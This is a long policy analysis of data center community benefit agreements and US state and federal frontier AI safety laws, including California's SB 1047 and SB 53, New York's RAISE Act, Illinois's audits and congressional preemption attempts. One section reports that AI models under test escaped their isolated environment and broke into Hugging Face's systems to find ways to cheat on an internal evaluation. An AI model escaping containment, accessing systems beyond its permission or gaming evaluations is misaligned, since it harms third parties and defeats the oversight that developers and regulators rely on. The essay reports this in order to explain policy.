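In December 2025 the Frederick County council created a data center zone of about 2,600 acres. More than 21,000 residents signed a petition against it (Baltimore Fishbowl, *Frederick County will limit new data center development*). In June 2026 a judge agreed with developers that the county's charter did not allow a referendum on the zone (Berg 2026, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*), and the Maryland Supreme Court then ended the dispute. The county executive, Jessica Fitzwater, responded by freezing new data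 center applications.

On September 1 Fitzwater announced a draft agreement with Catellus. Frederick County's *Community Benefit Agreement Feedback* (2026) lists these payments:

| Purpose | Millions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| Community center and recreational space | 40.0 |
| Elementary school renovations | 30.0 |
| Workforce training and technical education | 14.5 |
| Preserving farmland | 10.5 |
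| Landscaping, earth banks and trails | 10.0 |
| Community solar project | 5.0 |
| Fire engine | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **111.0** |

Catellus also offered to cut the planned buildings by 3.3 million square feet, or 19%, and to set aside 433 acres as a nature reserve. It would have reduced its maximum use of drinking water from 1.5 million gallons a day to 0.3 million, once a new system could supply treated wastewater for cooling.

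In return, the county would have frozen the zoning and development standards for the property for eight years, with a possible five-year extension. It could have tightened them only for health, safety or welfare reasons that applied across the county. It would also have had to pay its own legal costs in defending the project's approvals, according to WCBM's *Frederick data center deal promises $110M. What does the developer get?* (2026). Some residents and elected officials objected that the deal would limit what future county leaders could do.

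The payments were large for a county but small for the project. An industry-funded study, Sage Policy Group's *The Economic & Fiscal Impact of a Data Center Development* (2023), put the total investment at nearly $30 billion, so the $111 million package was about 0.4% of it. The package worked out to about $7.90 per square foot for the 14.1 million square feet that would have remained. The developer in St. Louis agreed to $30 per square foot, which would have come to $423 million in Frederick. But Catellus already had approval to build, so it had less to gain from a deal.

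Tax revenue from the campus was potentially worth far more to the county than the payments, but estimates of it differ widely. Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026) reports that Catellus projected $215 million a year in county taxes and fees once the campus was complete. Maryland Tech Council's *Quantum Frederick Will Support 48,000 Jobs in Frederick County* gives the 2023 study's estimate of $41 million a year in county taxes for a campus of similar size. The $110 million package therefore equaled about six months of the county's expected revenue from the campus by the developer's projection, or two years and eight months by the 2023 study's estimate.

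The draft contained no tax break. Frederick County could not tax data center equipment, which Festus and Warrenton could tax but mostly exempted. Catellus offered only its public support for a state bill that would give the county this power. Such a tax could easily have brought in more than the rest of the package, but the legislature might still have refused to pass the bill.

Fitzwater rejected the deal on September 14, two weeks after announcing it. Gibson reports in *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer* (2026) that the decision followed concerns from residents. Fitzwater also extended the pause on applications to July 2027, according to Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement* (2026).

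Local politics probably mattered more than the price. WTOP News' *Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries* (2026) describes how some Maryland politicians lost their primaries in June over data centers. Fitzwater faced an election in November. The official who signed would have taken the blame, even though the money would have gone to schools and parks.

The rejection may also have hurt residents. Catellus already had a 2021 development agreement and protected rights on part of the land. Without a new deal, it does not have to build the smaller campus or give up most of its drinking water.

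### Whether agreements changed designs

Some agreements cover how a data center runs as well as what its developer pays. The Lancaster agreement limits water use to 20,000 gallons a day and requires a closed-loop system, which reuses its cooling water. Pima County's requires air cooling, which needs much less water, although a developer in the Arizona desert might have chosen that anyway. The Frederick draft would have limited noise at the property line to 55 decibels, where the zoning allowed up to 70.

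These terms addressed specific complaints about water and noise, but they were less common than financial terms. Of the ten agreements in the federation's comparison, nine dealt with taxes and eight with financial contributions, while six mentioned water and five mentioned noise. Some of those mentions were weak. Lancaster's noise section, for example, sets no decibel limit and lets the municipality complain only once every two years.

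St. Louis put most of its design requirements in the building's permit. According to the City of St. Louis' *Data center permit approved*, at least half of the data center's energy must come from renewable sources within five years of opening. The site's total electricity use must also stay within 1.25 times what its computers use, which limits how much goes to cooling and other overhead. As permit conditions, these requirements apply even if the city never completes its agreement with the developer.

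A city council can reject a data center even after the developer improves the design. In Fredericksburg, Virginia, a developer lowered one building from 90 feet to 50 and turned its generators to face the highway, but city staff still found "significant unresolved issues" with water and power lines, Potomac Local News reported. In August 2026 the council voted 7–0 against a rezoning for what appears to be the same project, turning down a projected $23.4 million in tax revenue (Kiser 2026, *No Byte Tonight*).

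### Companies promise less secrecy and more money

As opposition became national, companies began making promises to every community at once. OpenAI published a plan for the areas around its Stargate data centers in January 2026. In February, Anthropic promised to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers caused.

The largest builders made new promises in October, a few weeks before midterm elections in which data centers had become an issue. Huamani (2026) describes these promises for the Associated Press in *'It's impossible to build without them'*. Amazon pledged to use cleaner backup generators and disclose more about its energy and water use. It also said it had stopped requiring officials to sign NDAs, as had Google and Microsoft. Meta said only that it was reviewing its use of them. Across the industry, companies were offering communities more money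 or promising to seek fewer tax breaks.

The companies combined these promises with public relations, arguing that data centers would raise local property values and that AI was good for the economy. A Google executive declined to call the opposition a "backlash" and said communities often had questions that the company needed to address.

Sam Burleigh, who helped start a residents' group in Montour County, Pennsylvania, called the commitments "propaganda." Several Senate Democrats published a report that month accusing the companies of using NDAs to shut out the public, aggressively seeking tax breaks, and not covering the full cost of the grid expansion they needed. Anita Verma-Lallian, a data center developer in Arizona, agreed that hiding a company's identity made people suspicious.

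This reception fits the model of self-regulation, in which a distrusted firm gains little from non-binding promises. Residents have no obvious way to enforce a general pledge, whereas the parties to a CBA can go to court. A promise on electricity prices becomes more reliable once a state regulator writes it into the data center's rates.

Ending NDAs would let residents find out about projects earlier. But it would not necessarily remove confidentiality clauses like DeKalb's from the agreements themselves, and developers that haven't promised to end NDAs could still use them.

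### Lawsuits, state politics and leaving

When opponents had a formal power to stop a project, some developers tried to defeat it in court, as with the Frederick referendum. According to *Data Center Opposition Playbook*, a website that campaigns against data centers, OpenAI and Oracle began building a $16 billion project in Saline, Michigan, after a lawsuit against a township that had voted 4–1 against the project.

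A court victory does not always end political opposition. In Frederick, one stopped a vote on the zone, but the county froze new applications within days, and Catellus still offered $111 million for protection from later councils.

Agreements can themselves limit local authority. DeKalb's agreement exempts the developer from local laws passed after the project's approval unless the developer accepts them. The Frederick draft would have treated many zoning changes as a breach of contract, and the county might have had to return money and pay penalties for them. Developers have a fair argument for such terms, since they may spend years building under rules that a new council could change. But the same terms can prevent residents from stopping the project even if they win the next election.

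States have so far given data center developers less help against cities than they gave Uber and Lyft. The Federation of American Scientists reviewed 12 state bills and executive orders on data centers, which is not a complete list. Most concern who pays for power, water and the grid, and none takes zoning powers away from towns, as the Federation describes them. New York's order imposed a statewide moratorium, and a South Carolina bill proposed one. States probably gave Uber and Lyft more help because ride-hailing was popular, whereas most people say they do not want a data center nearby.

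In statehouses, the companies have had more success winning tax breaks. In 2025 Kansas gave data centers that cost more than $250 million a 20-year exemption from state and local sales tax. But towns have begun to resist offering their own incentives. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% of voters supported a measure requiring a public vote before the city can offer a data center developer a tax incentive.

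A developer can also give up and look elsewhere, as Walmart often did after protests. Five of the 16 cancellations in Relae's latest count were withdrawals. Leaving probably hurts a data center developer more than it hurt Walmart, because few sites have enough power and land, and leaving helps less as moratoria spread. Still, a developer can leave a town more easily than a company could escape a safety law covering every model it sells in a large state.

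In Chandler, Arizona, former US senator Kyrsten Sinema, speaking for an industry group called the AI Infrastructure Coalition, warned that federal preemption might follow if cities did not cooperate. Residents packed the council meeting to oppose a proposed AI data center, and the council rejected it 7–0, according to Particle.news' *Chandler Rejects AI Data Center Rezoning After Lobbying Push*. The council still controlled the zoning, so the warning gave its members little reason to vote against those residents.

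## California, New York and Illinois: safety laws opposed, softened and copied

In August 2024 OpenAI argued that a California safety bill would drive companies out of the state. According to a copy of his statement on Longterm Wiki, the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would not exempt them because the bill applied to companies doing business in California. A data center developer can avoid a hostile town by building elsewhere, but a lab could avoid the bill only by giving up its customers in California, whose economy is larger than most countries'.

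The labs therefore had good reason to try to change the laws. Between 2024 and 2026, California rejected one frontier safety bill and passed a weaker one, New York cut back its bill to match California's law, and Illinois copied those rules and added audits. OpenAI opposed the bill California rejected, but by August 2026 it was asking the state to make its law stricter.

### The bill California's governor vetoed

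Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which few companies could afford. The Verge reported that the bill covered models costing more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt with further training).

The bill would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before it started training and to keep the ability to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill also provided for outside audits and a new Board of Frontier Models, according to a later summary by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The state attorney general could have sued for damages after a safety incident.

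OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. Google registered as opposed unless Wiener amended the bill, and Meta registered "concerns." Anthropic first offered to support the bill if it was amended. After Wiener made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the bill that month. According to San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition.

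Much of the public argument was about liability. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* recalls that opponents such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill's liability provisions would stifle small companies. Some also claimed, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail if other people misused their products.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules more firmly based on evidence. He then convened a group of AI experts, which published its recommendations in June 2025.

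### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener drew on the experts' report for a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed one year after the veto. SB 1047 would have made companies keep risk within reasonable limits, but SB 53 mainly makes them explain how they manage it.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duty | Take reasonable safeguards; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
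| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Audits | Required, by outside auditors | Not required; the framework must cover the use of outside assessors |
| Liability | Attorney general could sue for damages after an incident | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Disclosure | Attorney general could read the full safety plan | Companies may redact trade secrets if they explain why; the state has no right to see what they redacted |
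| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protected employees and contractors | Protects only employees who work on critical safety risks |

SB 53's full duties apply to developers that pass the same computing threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. San Francisco Public Press counted five: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

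A company's framework must explain, among other things, how it tests for dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. The law sets no standard for these measures, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following that framework, although the company may not make materially false statements about its risks.

### Who asked for the changes

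The expert group supplied the general approach, which it called "trust but verify." In July 2025 the Assembly committee added more of the group's recommendations to SB 53. Companies would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but they would not be required to have that ability. They would also have to pay for annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

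By September, legislators had removed most of the bill's verification requirements. The committee's analysis that month lists 13 ways they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns." They dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost whistleblower protection. Companies could send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, instead of publishing them as the July version would have required. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue, and for the largest labs the percentage is far lower.

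Another amendment barred California's cities and counties from passing their own regulations on frontier models. Tobacco companies had wanted the same combination of modest state requirements and limits on local rules, though cities had much less reason to regulate frontier models than they had to regulate smoking.

Removing audits was clearly a concession to opponents, since the governor's own experts had recommended outside assessment. It is harder to say which opponents asked for it. A spokesperson for Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall many details, and nobody in the Capitol took credit for the edits. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener also talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies.

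The bill's sponsors defended the final version. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group, told the committee that the last amendments addressed good-faith concerns and brought the bill closer to the experts' report (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Billen had a point about some of them, such as a new duty for smaller developers to publish basic information, but removing the audits moved the bill further from the report.

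A few requests can be traced to specific organizations. The state Chamber of Commerce objected to a process that required companies to explain their redactions, and said no disclosure at all would be better. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on August 11, 2025. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice for AI or a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency.

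OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code, and it was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it could have satisfied California with commitments it had made elsewhere. If the legislature had agreed, what California required would have depended on the European Union or on agreements between labs and a federal agency. The legislature made a much narrower concession in the final law, which allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate federal incident-reporting rules that companies can follow instead of the state's.

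Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, and its representative said so at the September 11 hearing. Google took no public position. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it. When a legislator asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, he declined to speak for them. But TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

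### New York's stricter bill becomes similar to California's

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still in committee. Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act, and an AI industry super PAC later spent heavily to oppose his campaign for Congress.

The RAISE Act that the legislature passed was stricter than the law California would later adopt. It prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had. Repeat violations carried fines of up to $30 million. State officials could read what a company had redacted from the public version of its safety plan, except where federal law protected that information. San Francisco Public Press notes that the bill also covered models derived from the most advanced ones.

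Its reporting rule covered incidents that had not yet hurt anyone. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights, for example, if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. California's September amendments had made such a theft reportable only if it led to death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the California bill, explained that thefts matter because someone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards.

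Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed the RAISE Act. Anthropic supported SB 53, but Jack Clark, who leads its policy work, also criticized the RAISE Act that June.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the prohibition on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million, the same 90% reduction as in California. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the California and New York laws, and the Illinois law that followed, as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement.

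Aligning New York's law with California's made the rules more uniform but also weaker, and the case for uniform rules justifies only some of the changes. Companies can reasonably argue that two states should not define a frontier model differently. But New York could have adopted California's definitions and still kept larger fines and its ban on releasing dangerous models.

### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree in Illinois

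In early 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited lawsuits over the worst AI disasters, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have been shielded from liability if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*.

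The word "recklessly" in SB 3444 would have made it harder for victims to win damages. People who sue over an injury can usually win by showing that the defendant was careless, which is easier to prove than recklessness. Under the bill, a lab that carelessly released a model that helped someone make a biological weapon might have owed the victims nothing. The bill would also have given labs valuable legal protection in return for publishing reports much like those California already required.

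Anthropic announced its opposition to SB 3444 in April. Cesar Fernandez, who leads the company's work with US state and local governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability," Fortune (2026) reported. As of April, the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) listed no action after the bill went to a Senate panel on AI and social media in February.

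The legislature instead turned to SB 315, which combined the California and New York template with annual outside audits. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With 'Reverse Federalism' Strategy* reported that OpenAI had endorsed the bill while Anthropic worked behind the scenes for a competing one, but Capitol News Illinois reported that both companies supported SB 315 throughout. By the final vote the companies had no visible disagreement, and the House passed the bill 110–0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

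The three laws now compare as follows:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the state attorney general can enforce each law, so people harmed by a model cannot sue under it. They can normally still sue for negligence, but SB 3444 would have restricted those lawsuits.

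Illinois went furthest on audits. Large developers must hire independent auditors every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. But the auditors check whether a company has followed its own framework, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so they can fault a lab for skipping a safety test only if the lab had promised to run it.

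### Reverse federalism

Lehane calls OpenAI's approach "reverse federalism," meaning that if enough states pass similar laws, they create something close to a national standard, which Congress can later write into federal law. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says these laws should all require developers to publish a safety framework and the results of their risk assessments, report serious incidents, and undergo independent audits. Lehane also warns states against "mission creep," such as managing national security risks or carrying out highly technical reviews, and would leave that work to federal experts.

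Matching state laws appeal to labs partly because they keep compliance costs down. A lab generally sells the same models throughout the country, so most of the work it does to comply with California's law also counts toward a matching law in New York. If New York used different definitions, the lab could need a separate set of tests and reports. The states that act first also matter more, because others may copy them. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), already describes the three states' laws as "essentially a national framework."

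Reverse federalism would give the labs some of the uniformity of a federal ceiling, but any state could still legally pass a stricter law. The labs would therefore have to keep persuading legislatures one at a time. That would give opponents of weak laws more chances than opponents of the tobacco companies had, because state laws backed by those companies stopped cities from acting.

The common template has so far led to both weaker and stronger state laws. New York gave up its larger fines and its ban on dangerous releases, whereas Illinois added an audit requirement that had failed in California and New York. Lehane included audits among the core elements nine days after Pritzker signed the Illinois law, and OpenAI has since backed audits in a Massachusetts bill. OpenAI would have had little reason to support audits if it only wanted to keep other states from going further than California.

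Nathan Calvin of Encode, who followed OpenAI's dealings with SB 53, was unimpressed by the name. "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Stan (2026) points out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that while OpenAI pursues its state strategy, its president helps fund a super PAC that wants a national framework to override state AI laws. The two efforts would work together if Congress adopted the states' template and then stopped states from adding to it. If Congress overrode state law and put little or nothing in its place, the laws Lehane praises would lose their force.

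### OpenAI asks California for a stricter law

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

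California's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, which required companies to report a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property," might have covered it. The September amendments limited the requirement to losses of control that caused death or bodily injury. Lawyers could disagree about whether the break-in met the older definition, but the amendment made it much easier to conclude that nobody had to report it.

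On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. The Next Web called OpenAI the first major lab to seek changes to the law. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure 18 days earlier.

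OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act on it. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

OpenAI had by then widened its support for regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on September 9, it called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four more California bills. One of them, SB 813, sets criteria for designating organizations that can assess AI safety independently. Another, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because they could add to differences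 between states' rules. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

### A change of view or a change of tactics

A cynic could explain most of this record without assuming that OpenAI changed its beliefs about risk. The company fought SB 1047, which threatened it with liability, and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed a version with small fines and no audits. It then promoted the weaker law as a model for other states. Lehane's September post lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported," without mentioning that the support came after the signing. In Illinois, OpenAI backed protection from lawsuits only a few months before it praised accountability.

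The timing of OpenAI's September endorsements also fits this account. OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day Newsom signed them, too late to help them through the legislature, and the endorsements carried little risk. The bills also create an auditing system for California without clearly requiring frontier labs to use it. According to a 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California had not yet enacted any independent audit requirement for AI.

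OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois is better evidence of a real shift, because the company endorsed the requirement before the vote and because trade groups opposed it. The August request also went beyond the template OpenAI had been promoting. It would have extended California's law to unreleased models, which labs had strong reasons to keep private, and it concerned a danger OpenAI had just discovered in its own systems. The company said stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

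Some of that cost might have been an advantage if competitors had to pay it too. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established labs, but also that the protections might be necessary. In the 2025 letter, Lehane had urged Newsom to spare small companies from rules that larger ones could bear more easily. Kimura's argument is weaker for SB 53 as it stands, because startups with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from most of the law's duties. The requirement would have affected OpenAI's direct rivals more.

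Because of that effect, either self-interest or concern about safety would have led OpenAI to make the August request. OpenAI had already expanded its own monitoring by September, so a legal requirement would have raised its costs less than those of a lab that had done nothing. But a lab that wanted to slow down for safety would also want its rivals to follow the same rules. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

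The Hugging Face incident complicates the question further because it probably made stricter legislation more likely, and it also gave OpenAI's leaders new evidence that an AI model could do serious harm before release. The model of self-regulation predicts that a firm will offer more as the threat of legislation grows. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier some of the companies asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

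Tactics are probably the better explanation for OpenAI's conduct through the spring of 2026. Since July, it has asked for rules that would have covered its own recent failure, which is hard to explain by tactics alone. The change seems limited to testing, monitoring and disclosure. In his September post, Lehane asks for mandatory safety requirements, audits and incident reports, but does not mention raising the fines or holding labs liable when a model causes a disaster.

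## Congress and the White House: attempts to override state AI laws

Illinois could add audits to California's template because no federal law stopped it. Congress could remove that freedom by preempting state laws. Between May 2025 and July 2026, members of Congress made four attempts to override state AI laws, and President Donald Trump made another by executive order. By early December 2026, none had overridden a state's frontier safety law.

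### What companies asked for in 2025

The labs made their requests before any state had such a law. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on a planned national AI strategy, and the labs and their trade groups replied in March.

OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced in 2025 and asked for relief from them. In return, labs would cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. OpenAI also argued that burdensome state laws would help China. In 2023 it had openly advocated requiring licenses for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), so its position had changed considerably in two years. The count of 781 was also a poor measure of the burden on companies, because most state bills never pass.

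Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on developing frontier models. Anthropic did not, and focused its submission on federal testing for national security risks, export controls on chips, and electricity supply.

Trade groups such as TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce also wanted a national standard that would override state laws. Google and its trade groups publicly agreed on this. Trade groups later opposed SB 53 and the Illinois audit bill while labs were neutral or supportive, so a trade group's position is weak evidence of what any one lab wants.

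### Ten years without state enforcement

In May 2025, Republicans on a House committee added a moratorium to a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It included no federal safety rules to replace those laws. The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

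Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Every provision in such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, and a ban on enforcing state laws does not obviously do either. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. This satisfied the Senate's parliamentarian, but it meant rural states could lose money for internet connections because of their AI laws.

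Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged senators to keep the moratorium, but Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, spoke against it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also spoke against it, calling it "too blunt" and asking Congress to require developers of powerful models to disclose how they test them and publish plans for reducing risks.

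Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium that exempted such laws and children's safety laws, provided they did not burden AI too heavily. A day later Blackburn withdrew from the deal and proposed removing the moratorium, which the Senate voted to do on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

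The moratorium had more support than that vote suggests. Two days earlier, a five-year version had seemed likely to pass. After Blackburn withdrew her support, its remaining supporters expected to lose and had little reason to go on record for it. Cruz himself voted to remove it.

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that they were circulating new preemption language. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the right place for the proposal. Neither chamber voted on it.

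### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed an order on December 11, days after the attempt to override state AI laws through the defense bill failed. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order directed federal agencies to use powers they already had.

The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states on the grounds that their AI laws unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal rules. The Commerce Department was to list state laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose access to part of a $42 billion broadband program, and other agencies could attach similar conditions to their grants. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways their own rules might override state laws.

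Finally, Trump's advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but exempt some, including those on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the proposed law, so they did not prevent the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. The order had criticized one state law by name, a Colorado statute against discrimination by AI systems. xAI sued in April to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on its side. By October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* was calling Colorado the test case. But a ruling on Colorado's law might settle little about frontier safety laws, because they impose different duties for a different purpose.

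The threat to broadband money did not deter the states that mattered most to the labs. New York and Illinois enacted frontier safety laws after the order, and California kept SB 53. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examined how California should implement SB 53, which had been law for more than a year. The order may have discouraged other legislatures, though that effect would be harder to see. In February, the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican member.

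The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that the order itself cannot displace a state's law. Only Congress, a court, or an agency acting under authority from Congress can do that.

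The request for draft legislation had the most influence on what followed. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but leave states more freedom to regulate how people use it. Both bipartisan proposals that came afterward made a similar distinction.

### A federal standard in exchange

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party joined them. Trump had just signed another order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

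The draft was the first of these attempts to offer binding safety rules in exchange for preemption. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Roll Call noted that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

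The draft would have made labs publish safety frameworks much like those California requires. It would also have authorized the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to run outside audits. Independent verification organizations would have regularly judged whether a lab's precautions were adequate, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Illinois's auditors, by contrast, check only whether a lab followed its own plan.

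Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Some conservatives also objected. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

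Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the frontier safety provisions. It narrowed the preemption and strengthened several duties. Most details of the July bill below come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, and the earlier reporting deadline comes from *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post comparing the two versions.

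| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
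| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum ordinary fine | $1 million per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The July bill would have required an annual compliance audit of every large developer. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have had to hire a licensed verification organization for continuous assessment. That organization would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

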